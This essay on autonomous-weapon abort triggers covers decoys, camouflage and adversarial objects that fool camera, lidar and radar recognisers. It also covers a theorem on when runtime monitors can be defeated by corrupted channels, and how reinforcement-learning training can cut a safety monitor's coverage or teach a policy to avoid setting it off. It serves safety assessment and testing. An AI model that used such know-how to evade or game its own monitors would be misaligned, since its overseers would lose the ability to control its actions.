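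Littlewood and Strigini still think probability is the right tool, because a defender doesn't know when or how an attack will come. They say past data can support a forecast of vandalism by large crowds, but they call statistical extrapolation "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack instead of over an average mix. Weapon testers could likewise report separate joint miss rates for smoke, decoys and clear air. Users would then not need to guess how often each occurs, though the figures would not cover a trick the testers had not thought of.

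### Decoys and disguises

Different sensors help as long as nothing defeats all of them at once, but armies are working on ways to do that. *New Army smokescreen disables radar tracking, infrared and more* (Szondy, 2026) describes US Army tests of a screen meant to block eyesight, night vision, infrared sensors and radar together. Such a screen removes information, so its effect depends on how the designer words the abort condition. A weapon that aborts when it detects people will detect nobody and continue the attack, while one that aborts unless it can confirm a permitted target will stop.

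Decoys are harder to deal with because they supply false information. According to Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024), a good one must match the real weapon's appearance, heat, radar return and sound. Fiorenza (2023) reported for Janes that Ukraine was receiving 44-kilogram inflatable copies of the Leopard 2A4 tank. The manufacturer, Inflatech, gives their "granularity" as 0.2 metres for appearance, 0.6 metres for heat and 4 metres for electronic sensors. If granularity means the smallest detail the decoy reproduces, the thermal camera in the earlier example could not see anything finer from beyond about 690 metres, where each pixel covers 0.6 metres. Flaws may show as the weapon gets closer, which is another reason to let the trigger act late in the approach.

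A second sensor makes the opponent's task harder only if the opponent has to defeat it separately. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about the internet's 13 root name servers. Physically attacking all of them takes nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, but if all 13 share a software flaw, the attacker needs to find it only once. The inflatable tank falls between these cases, because a single object has to fool several sensors, but that object weighs less than a person.

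Russia has used aerial decoys since 2024. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes cheap unarmed drones whose radar return is so close to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat them as threats. According to media reports, they make up half of some swarms. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and founded a company that makes decoys, wants armies to aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but he presents its effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observation. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

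Decoys can fool an outside supervisor too. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes how Ukrainian teams persuade Russian analysts that fake air-defence batteries are real by staying nearby, moving the dummy radar and launchers around, and tending to them after a strike. An operator watching a video feed, or an analyst checking older images, may therefore make the same mistake as the recogniser.

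Opponents also try to make real military objects unrecognisable. In 2026 Russian troops painted vivid stripes on their vehicles. Todd Humphreys, whose Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas published *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says the stripes make the vehicles look unlike the classifier's training images, though any one pattern would work only until developers retrained the model. Russia has also laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, US Central Command's technology chief says that many vision models then struggle to recognise the object as an aircraft. A weapon that aborts when an object looks unfamiliar might spare a bus with an unusual roof, but it would also spare a military vehicle with unusual paint.

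Soldiers can go further and make a military object look civilian. In the First World War the British navy sent out Q-ships, armed vessels that looked like merchant steamers until a submarine surfaced nearby. A carrier that looks like a farm lorry to every sensor would make the weapon abort because it detected the wrong class of target. Additional Protocol I permits camouflage and decoys. It is less clear how this permission and the ban on perfidy (the hostile use of feigned protected status) apply to tricks aimed at software. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* observes that few writers have examined how such tricks interact with the rules on precautions and perfidy. If a deceived weapon hits something else, it is also uncertain which side had the attacker's duties. Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* proposes deciding this by what harm was foreseeable.

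### Tests of deception against several sensors

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how much deliberate deception can raise the joint miss rate. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) counted an attack as successful only when the camera model and the lidar model both failed to detect an object the researchers had prepared. In 100 driving scenarios, the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time with every type of object and every pair of models. By contrast, in the ordinary street scenes that Cao, Jaber and colleagues studied, lidar found 72% of the nearby objects that the camera missed. The correlation between two sensors' misses in ordinary scenes is therefore a poor guide to scenes that someone has designed.

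An opponent may not need to know exactly which models a weapon uses. When the researchers tried objects prepared for one pair of models on another pair, the objects still worked about 75% of the time. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also describes a study that used one object against camera, lidar and radar at once.

Other experiments create objects that aren't there. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false camera and lidar data into 400 recorded scenes. The detector detected the false object in 85.5% of them, including 83% of the scenes with a false pedestrian. This is weak evidence about real attacks, because the researchers edited recordings rather than deceiving physical sensors. But it shows that agreement between two sensors proves little if one opponent can influence both. A false pedestrian could stop a weapon that aborts when people are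 present.

Combining sensors in one network can also leave the second sensor with little influence. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five camera-radar systems. In one detector, the strongest vertical blur of the camera image lowered the detection score by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by only 3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. False radar data does little damage because the system discards most of it. But the system may also discard correct radar data that contradicts the camera, which is the data an abort trigger needs.

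A 2022 RAND report was more reassuring. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They take a lot of knowledge to design and are difficult to carry out in the field, and combining different sensors reduces the risk further. However, RAND noted that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. Examples include smoke, paint and inflatable tanks, some of which already work against several sensors. The report therefore gives stronger reasons not to fear elaborate attacks on a particular network than not to fear decoys.

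### Two courses of events that look the same

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) proves a limit on every monitor of a certain kind, whereas an experiment can show that one monitor fails against one trick. The theorem covers mobile phone networks in which a learned controller moves traffic between cells. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the network's load and hands control to a simple, verified fallback before a cell overloads. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, and an attacker may own some of those phones.

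The theorem assumes that there is no measurement noise and that the attacker can put any values on up to q measurement channels and also influences the learned controller. The monitor must not interrupt while the load is within its permitted range. Under these conditions, the monitor keeps the network safe against every such attack if and only if the safety-relevant part of the network's state can still be recovered after any 2q channels are removed.

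The number is 2q instead of q because the attacker can exploit the monitor's inability to tell which channels are false. Suppose a safe and an unsafe course of events would produce different readings on only 2q channels. The unsafe course is the real one, but the attacker controls half of those channels and makes them show the readings of the safe course. The other half correctly show the readings of the unsafe course. Together, these readings could mean that the first half is false and the network is in danger, or that the second half is false and the network is safe. Each explanation requires only q false channels, so both are possible. Because the readings are identical in both cases, neither more computing power nor more training data can distinguish them.

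In one simulation, the attacker controlled two channels of a network that could tolerate only one compromised channel. A monitor that relied on a single explanation, which the attacker could choose, never intervened. The load deviation reached about 53 times the overload limit.

The monitor needs only partial information about the network. On a six-cell test network, it could tolerate one false channel when recovering the load of every cell, and three when recovering only the total load. Similarly, an abort trigger needs to determine only whether the target is permitted, not whether it is a bus or an ambulance.

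### Two sensors, then three

Suppose a weapon has a camera and a thermal sensor, each of which labels the object ahead as a carrier or a bus. Each label is right unless the opponent has corrupted that channel, and the opponent can corrupt only one. If the camera returns "carrier" and the thermal sensor returns "bus", the object may be a carrier with a false thermal signature or a bus that the camera has misidentified. Here q is 1, so the theorem requires that the object still be identifiable after any two channels are removed, which is impossible with only two sensors.

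Adding a radar solves the problem if the radar can tell a bus from a carrier without the other two sensors. If two of the three sensors then return "bus" and one returns "carrier", the object must be a bus, because it could be a carrier only if two channels were false. But if the radar measures only length, and the bus is as short as a carrier, the radar cannot tell them apart and the weapon is no better off than it was with two sensors.

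The opponent's power depends on the number of sensors and on the rule for stopping:

| Sensors | Channels the opponent can corrupt | When the weapon aborts | Can the opponent cause an attack on a bus? | Can the opponent stop an attack on a carrier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One | Only if the object is certainly a bus | Yes | No |
| Two | One | If the object could be a bus | No | Yes |
| Three | One | Under either rule | No | No |
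| Three | Two | If the object could be a bus | No | Yes |

If each sensor can settle the question alone, the weapon needs 2q + 1 sensors to avoid both dangers when an opponent can corrupt q of them. That is five sensors if the opponent can corrupt two, and seven if the opponent can corrupt three. A single decoy that matches a tank's look, heat and radar return corrupts three sensors.

The theorem applies to target recognition only by analogy. Al-Eryani's proof uses a known mathematical model of how load spreads between cells, and no comparable model describes how tanks and buses appear to a recogniser. Recognisers also make mistakes without an opponent. For a weapon, q is hard to count because a single smoke screen may affect every sensor. The theorem also concerns false measurements and excludes an attacker who changes the real conditions, which the sensors then measure accurately. A photograph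 of an inflatable tank, for example, is accurate, and only the label "tank" is wrong. The analogy therefore works only if each channel includes the recogniser as well as the sensor.

### Channels the opponent cannot influence

One of Al-Eryani's two remedies is to add measurements that the attacker cannot influence. In a phone network, these are counters inside the base stations. If the trusted counters alone reveal the safety-relevant state, the monitor can ignore every phone. On the six-cell network, the monitor could tolerate one false phone channel with two trusted counters, and all six with three.

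Encryption does not make a channel trustworthy in this sense. A phone can send an authentic, accurate report of a poor signal that its owner deliberately caused. A weapon's camera can likewise send an encrypted, unaltered image of a decoy.

Few of a weapon's channels meet this standard. Jamming cannot affect its clock and inertial sensors, but they do not help it identify a bus. The opponent also cannot alter a list of protected sites that analysts compiled before the flight, but the list does not cover a moving bus. The best example is an encrypted reply from a friendly vehicle, which determines whether the weapon should spare that vehicle regardless of what the cameras show, but civilian vehicles have no such signal.

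Even if an operator's command travels over an authenticated link, the opponent may have influenced the image on which the operator based it. An observer who watches the target from another direction, or who saw soldiers inflate it as a decoy that morning, is harder to fool, but the opponent may still be able to influence that observer's judgement.

### Aborts at the opponent's command

The other remedy is to stop whenever any consistent interpretation is unsafe. A single perception system can use a similar set of interpretations when it is unsure, but the monitor's set includes every interpretation that up to q false channels could explain. In the theorem's noise-free case, this set always contains the true interpretation, so the monitor cannot miss a danger. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the monitor handed control to the fallback at step 13, and the load deviation never exceeded 58% of the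 limit. For a recogniser, the guarantee fails if the set omits the true interpretation, as it would if every channel confidently labelled a plated bus a carrier.

With two sensors, this remedy is the one-out-of-two rule from reactor protection. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs the power company money but rarely benefits an enemy, while an unnecessary weapon shutdown in war does benefit the enemy. Al-Eryani writes that an attacker who can push the system to the monitor's trigger point "owns the switch". The remedy turns a hidden safety failure into a visible loss of service whose timing the attacker controls.

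A weapon can lose many valid attacks this way. In the earlier example, two independent channels mistakenly stopped almost 40 of 1,000 valid attacks. If the opponent can make one channel return "bus" for half of the carriers, that number rises to about 520. Such deception may be cheap. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports on mannequins in Russian trenches that are supposed to attract fire. A similar figure beside a gun might instead stop a weapon that aborts when its camera detects a person.

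The user could set the weapon to abort only if both channels signal an abort. Deceiving one channel would then no longer stop an attack on a carrier, but it would let an attack on a bus go ahead even if the other channel had recognised the bus. Adding sensors would ease this trade-off only if the opponent could not deceive them together.

The party under attack benefits from every abort, even when the weapon has misidentified the target. It can try a disguise, see whether the drones turn away, and change the disguise the next day. The passengers on the bus benefit only if the weapon recognises them as civilians, and they cannot find out which features it uses. If soldiers copy those features, developers may train the recogniser to ignore them, which makes real civilians harder to recognise. A weapon could therefore abort half its attacks because of disguised carriers and still hit the bus.

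## Whether a measured level of independence lasts and can be shown

A measured joint miss rate can become obsolete if an opponent changes the scenes or the weapon's own developers change the software. Coverage, the share of the policy's errors that the trigger catches, depends on which errors the policy makes, so an update to the policy can change coverage even if the trigger stays the same.

In the earlier example with hard scenes, the policy made 20 errors. The trigger caught 77% of them and missed about 4.5, nearly all in hard scenes. If further training removes the 5 errors in easy scenes, the policy makes a quarter fewer errors, but the trigger still misses about 4.5 wrongful attacks, so its coverage falls to 70%.

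The weapon becomes more dangerous only if training also creates new errors. For instance, an update might remove 10 errors that the trigger used to catch and add 2 that it misses. The policy then makes 12 errors instead of 20, but 6.5 wrongful attacks get through instead of 4.5, and coverage drops to 46%. Developers who tested only the policy would report 40% fewer errors, even though the weapon now hits 44% more protected objects. If they tested only the trigger, on a fixed set of images, they would find no change.

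### A driving controller at five stages of training

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car and found no earlier study of the question. A single neural network drove the car. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards for good results. A monitor used lidar and geometry, with no machine learning, to track the objects ahead and estimate their relative speed. It braked if the car came too close to stop. The monitor and the controller shared no sensor or model.

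The researchers saved the controller at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each trip first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the controller's recorded actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, an unnecessary stop early in the trip might have kept the car from reaching the hazard.

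These are the results with twice the normal number of other vehicles:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage of the monitor | Crashes per km, controller and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 26%, but the crash rate with the monitor rose by 18% because coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60. The crash rate with the monitor also rose in the other three traffic conditions, by 4% to 14%. An assessor who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5 would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

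The monitor prevented most crashes at every stage, and the car with the monitor was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. Coverage stayed level or rose slightly between stages 1 and 2, so more training does not always reduce it.

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. Even the best version of their controller crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in the lightest traffic, so the car was far from roadworthy. They followed only one course of training. In their set-up, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, although hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. If nearly all 600 trips in each traffic condition ended in a crash, the fall in coverage is too large to be chance. The 18% rise in crashes is less certain on its own, but the increases in the other three conditions support it.

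No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a better-trained car or several training runs, so it is still unknown how often training has this effect. The result is discouraging for weapon designers because the monitor's coverage fell even though it used a different sensor and a different method, as engineers recommend.

### A policy rewarded for completing missions

Developers could also train a weapon's policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward for each completed mission. Applying the driving result to such a policy is an inference. The most direct parallel is that training removes the errors the trigger used to catch. The policy might learn to stop attacking buses whose windows show clearly, which the trigger would have caught anyway, but still attack plated buses at dusk. This effect can occur without any connection between the policy and the trigger.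 It is the only effect described here that an experiment has shown, and only in one simulated car.

A policy might also learn to avoid setting off the trigger. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) describes a driving system with a learned controller and a safety controller that can override it. The learned controller is penalised each time the safety controller takes over, so it learns to choose actions that do not cause an override. This is intended to produce a car that rarely needs intervention, but the learned controller would also avoid the penalty by taking a dangerous action that the safety controller failed to detect. The design shows that developers do penalise interventions, but it does not show that policies learn which dangers a monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues left open whether training a controller on the monitor's alerts would make the loss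 of coverage worse.

A weapon's policy would not need an explicit penalty, because an aborted mission earns no reward. Suppose it approaches 950 lawful targets and 50 protected objects, and the targeting software mistakes one of the 50 for a target. The policy can approach from the side or from the front, where fewer of a bus's windows are visible:

| Approach | Lawful attacks the trigger stops | Targeting errors it catches | Lawful attacks completed | Average wrongful attacks |
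|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 10% | 70% | 855 | 0.3 |
| Front | 2% | 40% | 931 | 0.6 |

The front approach scores higher even if the reward counts a wrongful attack as 99 times as bad as a completed mission is good. The side approach scores higher only if the ratio is above about 253. The front approach is better by the designer's own valuation, so training has not malfunctioned. But if testers measured 70% coverage when the policy still approached from the side, that figure is now wrong. Developers could prevent this by training the policy without the trigger, so that aborts never occur during training, but training could still remove the errors the trigger used to catch.

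If the trigger and the policy share a recogniser, training on the mission reward may alter that recogniser. Training strengthens the features that help to complete missions and may weaken features that only the trigger needs, such as a row of windows. The trigger's input would then get worse even though its code had not changed. This too is an inference, and Terrosi and colleagues could not have observed the effect because their monitor was separate.

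The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists a related risk for systems that keep learning after deployment, "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. Such a system can also lose the ability to handle rare but important situations that do not occur in its everyday use. A designer can protect the trigger by giving it a frozen copy of the recogniser, but this requires extra computing power on the weapon. The copy keeps the trigger's input stable but does not stop the policy from changing which errors it makes.

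### The number of demands in a trial

Coverage can change with each update, so testers need to know how much testing it takes to measure the joint miss rate again. If the two channels miss together with probability p, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see none can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, the value at which that chance falls to 5%.

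| Joint miss rate to support | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 demands | Demands needed, with no joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 150 |
| 0.45% | 4.5 | About 670 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1,500 |
| 0.04% | 0.4 | 7,500 |

The last row, 0.04%, is the joint miss rate for two independent channels that each miss 2% of demands. A weapon with exactly this rate would have only a 5% chance of completing 7,500 demands without a joint miss. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 0.003%, or about one-thirteenth of the claimed rate. If testers see one joint miss, they need about 11,900 demands in total to support the 0.04% claim.

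Each demand must be a separate occasion on which the weapon ought to abort, and together the demands must represent the conditions in which people will use the weapon, so flying past the same bus 7,500 times would not count. At 20 suitable approaches a day, a team would need 375 days to complete 7,500.

The result would also apply to only one version of the policy and trigger. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the whole combination again whenever the learned part changes, which they call much more onerous than assessing the two parts separately. With four significant updates a year, supporting a claim of 0.04% would require 30,000 demands annually, and supporting the weaker claim of 0.2% would require 6,000.

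### Testing each channel separately

If testers were allowed to assume independence, they would need 300 demands instead of 7,500. They could show that each channel misses at most 2% of demands, which takes 150 demands per channel without a miss, and multiply the two rates to get 0.04%.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, analysed systems in which three programs vote. The formula for the failure of such a system includes the probability that each pair of programs fails together. Testers have to measure that probability directly, because the programs' individual failure rates do not determine it. Similarly, if each of a weapon's two channels has a 2% miss rate, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 2%.

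A short test without joint failures does not establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 in 100 million per hour, which is over 300 times too low. Similarly, if a weapon's true joint miss rate is 0.2%, testers have a 55% chance of seeing no joint miss in 300 demands, and they might then wrongly accept a rate of 0.04%.

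Butler and Finelli considered much stricter requirements, such as a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testing a single system to that standard would take over a million years. A large trial could measure a joint miss rate of 0.04%, so their conclusion that testing is infeasible does not apply to this example, though their objection to assuming independence still does.

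*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) offers a compromise. Assessors first state how confident they are that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would. They then update this belief using the number of demands on which the system has worked, and take the most pessimistic estimate consistent with their stated confidence. The simplest version treats each channel's own miss rate as known.

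For two channels that each miss 2% of demands, an assessor with 90% confidence would start with an estimated joint miss rate of 0.24%. After 1,000 demands without a joint miss, the estimate falls to about 0.044%. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would estimate about 0.15% after the same 1,000 demands. These estimates are averages, not 95% bounds, so they do not show that 1,000 demands can replace 7,500. The difference between them shows how much of the apparent reduction in testing comes from the initial belief. High confidence would be hard to justify for two recognisers, because researchers have mostly measured correlations well above zero between vision models, and between cameras and lidar.

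### Simulation, recordings and hard scenes

Nuclear engineers can run very large tests by simulation. Littlewood and Povyakalo mention that the assessment of a proposed British reactor's control functions might use 50,000 test cases. It is harder to simulate what a weapon's sensors would detect on a street at dusk than to simulate a reactor's temperature and pressure.

The Department of Defense guidebook puts the combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action that an autonomous system could face in the billions to trillions. Simulators that run faster than real time can cover many of them, but only with simplifications that reduce accuracy. Realistic exercises are more accurate but too slow and expensive to cover many. The guidebook therefore recommends combining several methods, starting with single components, such as a target detector and its camera, and working up to the whole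 system.

A simulator used to measure joint misses has to reproduce the causes that affect both channels. If it dims the camera image at dusk but leaves out the sun-heated ground that confuses the infrared sensor, the simulated infrared channel will make up for camera misses more often than the real one would. The simulated joint miss rate could then be far too low, even if the camera images were highly realistic. Terrosi and colleagues had to simplify their simulated lidar because a full simulation would have taken too much computing power.

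Recorded sensor data avoids artificial images, and testers can run it through each new version of the software overnight. But the recordings show only the approaches that the old policy flew. If the new policy comes in lower or from the front, the trigger will receive images that are not in the recordings. Testers can therefore use the recordings to detect a change in a shared recogniser, but not a policy that has learned to approach where the trigger does not activate. The recordings also become less useful as a test if developers train on them or use the results to choose between versions.

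Testers can also save effort by testing the trigger only on the policy's errors. If the policy makes errors on 2% of demands, 7,500 demands produce about 150 errors. If the trigger catches all 150, its coverage is at least 98%, with 95% confidence. Testers could look for these errors in simulation or recordings, then recreate the scenes with real vehicles and sensors. This would replace thousands of flights with 150, provided that the errors they found were typical of those in combat. The next update may change the policy's errors, and testers would then have to collect a new set.

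Testers can also seek out hard scenes, which is an efficient way to reject a bad design. In the earlier example, hard scenes made up 5% of demands, and two separately built recognisers jointly missed 9% of them. A trial with 400 hard scenes would produce about 36 joint misses, while 400 random demands would produce about 2. The guidebook describes software that searches a simulation for conditions under which a system's behaviour changes abruptly, which could help testers choose such scenes.

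Hard scenes are less useful for proving that a design is good. After 375 hard demands without a joint miss, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that hard scenes contribute at most 0.04% to the overall joint miss rate. They would still need about 7,100 further demands to show that easy scenes, which make up the other 95% of demands, add no more than another 0.04%. The calculation also assumes that 5% of scenes are hard, and an opponent can change that share by using smoke.

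### US military test rules

The guidebook reprints the testing rules in Directive 3000.09. After a weapon's initial operational tests, developers must check after every further change that "critical safety features have not been degraded". They must use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states, which may need further tests. The armed service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more testing. The directive's pending revision may change these rules.

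An abort trigger would presumably count as a critical safety feature. But testers following the rule could still miss a loss of coverage if they examined the trigger by itself. An unchanged trigger gives the same answers on the same images, so they would have to test it with the new policy. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. Quick reprogramming helps a weapon keep up with new camouflage, but frequent updates leave less time to measure the joint miss rate of each version.

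The non-binding guidebook recommends runtime assurance, the method behind the F-16's automatic recovery. One advantage it lists is that test teams can reuse the same monitoring system with different algorithms and across several programmes. The driving experiment suggests that teams cannot assume a reused monitor will catch the same share of another controller's errors.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more detailed requirements for operational testing of systems with AI. Testers must keep test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. This data must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, and which tests follow. Testers must consider each model and the combined results of all the models in a system, which could include cases that a policy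 and its trigger both miss. The manual calls for simulation of rare and dangerous conditions, but it sets no acceptable miss rate or minimum number of demands.

The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, because the Pentagon considered its test procedures for that kind of AI too immature. A policy trained on mission rewards would therefore fall outside the manual, even though such training could teach it to avoid aborts. The directive's general rules would still apply if the policy controlled an autonomous weapon.

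Changes in use can make a trial result obsolete even if the software stays the same. The guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. If testers measured an autonomous weapon's joint miss rate on remote roads, the result would be weak evidence of its performance in a town.

The manual requires test organisations to support monitoring after fielding, including timely detection of changes in the input data and the ability to restore an earlier software version. Monitoring is harder with a weapon that destroys itself when it attacks. Self-driving cars usually survive their mistakes and can send back the sensor data. A drone that aborts may also return with its recordings, but one that hits a bus destroys them unless it has already transmitted them. The surviving records would then show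 the errors that the trigger caught but not the joint misses.
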